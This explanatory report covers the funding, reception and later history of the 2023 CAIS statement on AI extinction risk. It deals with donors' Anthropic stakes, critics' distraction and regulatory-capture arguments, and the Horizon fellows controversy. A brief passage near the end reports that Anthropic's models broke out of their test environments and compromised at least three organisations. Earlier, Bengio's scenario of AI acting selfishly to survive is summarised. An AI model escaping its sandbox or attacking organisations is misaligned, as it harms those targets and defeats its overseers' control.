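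As Open Philanthropy later withdrew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended larger grants from Tallinn. From the second half of 2023 to 2026, these grants totaled about $4.1 million for CAIS and $3.8 million for the separate CAIS Action Fund. By 2026 the two men's positions had reversed, and Tallinn's entry omitted more about CAIS's current funding than Moskovitz's did.

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, as Fortune reported, and its money made up almost all of CAIS's income in 2022. All three of these donors to CAIS had thus invested in Anthropic. This does not show that they coordinated or that CAIS wrote the statement to help the company. They had moved in overlapping circles, where many people believed both that AI was dangerous and that careful developers should build it. But the overlap between donors and investors is a good reason for disclosure, because a reader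 who knew of only one such donor might have dismissed it as a coincidence.

CAIS could have disclosed this in two sentences below the list of signatories, naming its main donors and saying which of them had signed or held shares in an AI company. Open Philanthropy did better in 2017, when it published its staff's personal ties to OpenAI alongside the grant. But it discussed Vicarious there as another possible leader in AI research without mentioning that Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in the company.

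## How the statement and its funders were received

### The first reports

The first news reports concentrated on a few famous signatories. Of ten early articles, all name Altman, nine name Hinton, eight name Hassabis, four name Bengio and none name Moskovitz. Two of the articles are from Fortune, and the other eight are from the New York Times, the Associated Press, NPR, the BBC, Deutsche Welle, the Los Angeles Times, ABC News in the United States and the ABC in Australia.

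Reporters also mentioned signatories from outside the AI industry. Zahn (2023), in *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, highlighted Grimes, McKibben and the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. But the Center for AI Safety's press release included the inventor of internet telephony among its notable signatories and left out Moskovitz, so a reporter working from it would have had no reason to look for him.

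CAIS timed the statement to coincide with a US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, where politicians expected to discuss AI rules, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). When reporters asked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about the warning, he said he wanted people "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this", according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. He had met the heads of major AI companies the week before, had raised the subject with other G7 leaders and planned to raise it again in the United States. He also stressed the benefits of AI, such as new antibiotics, and announced no new measure.

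The statement doesn't fully explain Sunak's interest in extinction risk. On the day CAIS published it, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that Sunak's office and a White House strategy document had already mentioned the risk.

### The missing mechanism and the nuclear comparison

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher and teacher, was one of the first experts to object that he could not see how the disaster would happen. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the following week, he acknowledged that AI carried risks, including bias, job losses and concentrated power, but wrote, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He kept an open mind out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, and promised to talk to people who might be able to explain it.

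Ng also passed on a claim by the computer scientist Chris Manning that a large, quiet majority of the AI community did not share these fears. LeCun had written that the most common reaction among AI researchers was "face palming". Hendrycks had told the New York Times almost the opposite, that many more researchers were worried than their colleagues thought. All three claims were impressions, and none was backed by a count.

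CAIS deliberately left mechanisms out of the statement, but just before the launch it had published a discussion of Bengio's ideas, and DW summarised his four routes to disaster. Someone might order an AI to do harm. Developers might specify a goal badly, or a system might adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. Competition might also favour AI systems that behave selfishly to survive, as evolution does with animals. Bengio also proposed remedies, including more safety research and a temporary ban on AI systems that act in the real world. Ng could have found possible mechanisms in this material, but it does not establish that any of them would cause extinction rather than a smaller catastrophe.

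Lazar, Howard and Narayanan attacked the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that COVID-19 was still spreading and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, but they thought most signatories expected runaway AI only after some scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. They added that the company heads should shut down their data centres at once if they really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

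Hendrycks agreed with part of this, telling the Associated Press that the signatories were not worried about the chatbots already in use, in a story KSL ran as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*. He compared the signatories to nuclear scientists in the 1930s, who could warn about a bomb that did not exist yet. As for shutting down, Hinton had already explained that he did not sign the pause letter because he thought a halt would fail: "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

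The statement's supporters and critics agreed that the AI of 2023 was not about to kill everyone, but differed on how early to prepare for the danger. A danger 20 years away is already urgent if the precautions take 20 years, but Lazar and his co-authors doubted that people could prepare well for systems they could not yet describe. They preferred to build institutions that would deal with existing harms and could later handle new ones. The critics were right that CAIS's one-sentence statement gave no evidence for its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so readers had to rely on the signatories' authority or look for the arguments elsewhere.

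Lazar and colleagues also took "risk from AI" to imply a machine acting on its own, and thought the danger of people misusing AI was more likely and would come sooner. The statement's wording doesn't exclude misuse. When Moskovitz talked to Ferriss that summer, his own first example was a person using AI to engineer a pathogen.

### Marketing and distraction

The suspicion that AI executives were advertising their products predated the statement. In March, Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant wrote that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for an executive like Altman. The newspaper's *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument on the day the statement was released.

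The argument gives Altman a motive, but it doesn't explain why so many professors with no AI product to sell also signed, or why Hinton left Google to speak freely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, also questions whether warnings of extinction caused the surge in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and faster development then made more people worry. Moskovitz did have something to advertise, since he sold AI features at Asana and owned part of Anthropic. But his signature can have brought them little publicity, because the main news reports did not mention it.

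More critics complained that the statement was a distraction. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" companies were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films. Meyer quoted her in Fortune and largely agreed. Elizabeth Renieris, a researcher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC she was more worried about unfair automated decisions, misinformation and the transfer of wealth to a few companies that train their systems on other people's work.

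Hendrycks replied on Twitter that societies can manage several risks at once. "It's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'", he wrote, in a thread quoted in Michigan Public's *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023). He thought it would be as reckless to ignore present harms as to consider only those. He told the BBC that work on today's problems could also help with later ones. McKibben, who has spent decades campaigning on climate change, had more reason than most to worry that AI would draw public attention away from it. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore early warnings about the climate and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

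Nature's editors sided with the critics in a 2023 editorial, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harm. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

The researchers Hoes and Gilardi ran an experiment to test whether concern about existential risk from AI reduces concern about its current harms. People who had read stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, treats the result as evidence against the idea that existential risk distracts individuals from current harms. The review leaves open what happens in institutions,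 where officials have to divide money, staff and time.

In late 2023, governments differed in how much they focused on severe AI risks. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and privacy as well as the most dangerous capabilities. In November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government hosted an international AI summit that concentrated on the severe risks.

### Regulatory capture

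A third suspicion was that the signatories wanted regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules governing them to their own advantage. Lazar and his co-authors wrote that the industry leaders on the list had proposed regulations that "would further cement their power". They distrusted these leaders, comparing them to people who wanted to profit from a fire and also be "trusted as the firefighters".

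On the day of the launch, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook asking for regulation and then getting a say when lawmakers wrote it. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funders. A reporter could have traced the funding through Open Philanthropy's published grants to Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had signed the statement, though he had left Facebook 15 years earlier.

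Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who had signed, saw the executives' signatures as an opportunity for governments. He told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the executives had now declared themselves "willing to be regulated", and he wanted regulators to act on it. Altman had given some reason to doubt that willingness by threatening to withdraw OpenAI from the European Union over its planned AI law, though he then partly took the threat back. The threat is consistent with wanting only rules that suited OpenAI, as critics suspected, although an executive who simply wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors might have welcomed the law.

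### Politico and the Washington fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published an investigation by Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which identified Moskovitz and Tuna as the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Bordelon wrote it had "effectively created" in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

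Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing developers of advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had circulated a licensing plan that he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet.

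Critics told Bordelon that this network was pushing Congress to focus on speculative dangers and adopt rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would further entrench the few companies that could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave a more specific version of the distraction argument, saying Congress has so little time for technology that "we get one shot". Hendrycks's "yes/and" is a weaker answer to this version, because a legislature may pass only one AI bill in several years even if its members care about every risk.

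There were also concerns about who employed the fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for them to draft laws that might benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the group had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the group or its funders, and said it also supported people who did not share its concern about catastrophes. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said Horizon did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared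 its interest in global catastrophic risks, but it also promised to value "ideological diversity".

On licensing, Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups building less dangerous systems. His point and Raji's can both be true, because a small company with a modest product would benefit from being exempt, while one trying to catch up with OpenAI would face the full cost. The industry was also divided on licensing. Altman supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written in June that it "looks like picking winners".

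Bordelon presented stronger evidence of access and shared beliefs than of results. Blumenthal's and Heinrich's offices said the senators made their own decisions, although Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said its fellow had little involvement in AI policy.

Bordelon wrote that some effective altruists at leading AI companies had signed the CAIS statement, a letter in May warning of extinction, and that CAIS had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. He did not mention that Moskovitz had signed it, or that CAIS had received two other grants before the launch. He based his case about Moskovitz's influence on money and business ties. One of these ties brought money to Moskovitz's company, Asana, when Altman led a $50 million investment in it in 2016, the year before Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

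Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested in Anthropic for the same reason he gave to charity, to address "safety and security issues", and that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said this less than five months after he signed the CAIS statement and more than a year before he moved the shares into a non-profit.

Four days later Lazzaro (2023) took the accusation further, telling Fortune's readers that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the fellowships, because Bordelon had found many of the fellows' jobs on Horizon's public website, but it fairly describes Alstott's request for secrecy. By 2025 conservatives were making the complaint as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* again traced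 Horizon's initial funding to Open Philanthropy, and also covered the dispute over selling advanced chips to China.

### The argument in 2026

The distraction charge returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk supported a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) wrote that talk of existential risk was a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believed. She pointed out that they were speaking up just as opposition to data centres was growing.

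Lennard cited the 2023 statement as an earlier example but objected to its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She argued that countries have done so little to prevent either that ranking AI alongside them promises hardly anything. She also acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the latest warnings, which complicates the view that such warnings are meant to attract investors.

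Four days earlier, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) had accepted that people could reasonably suspect AI companies of issuing warnings for marketing and regulatory capture. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, still thought the public should take the warnings seriously. That week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew 159 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's post, since he was attacking his former employers.

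Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. These incidents show AI systems getting past limits that their developers had set, but they leave Ng's question about extinction open.

Public opinion had moved closer to the statement, at least on the danger. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, 41% were concerned.

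The signatories had asked for the danger to be treated as a priority, but far fewer people treat it as one than think it is likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues.

### Later statements that asked for more

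Later organisers were less cautious than CAIS was in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a conditional ban. By September 2026, two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed this one too. The request was less drastic than a ban, but unlike the 2023 statement, it proposed something for a government to do.

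CAIS became more confrontational. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, CAIS released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. CAIS counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Its 2023 press release had listed Anthropic's Amodei among the notable signatories of the earlier statement.

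Moskovitz's call for a slowdown came the next day, but he addressed it to all the leading developers, while CAIS had singled out one.
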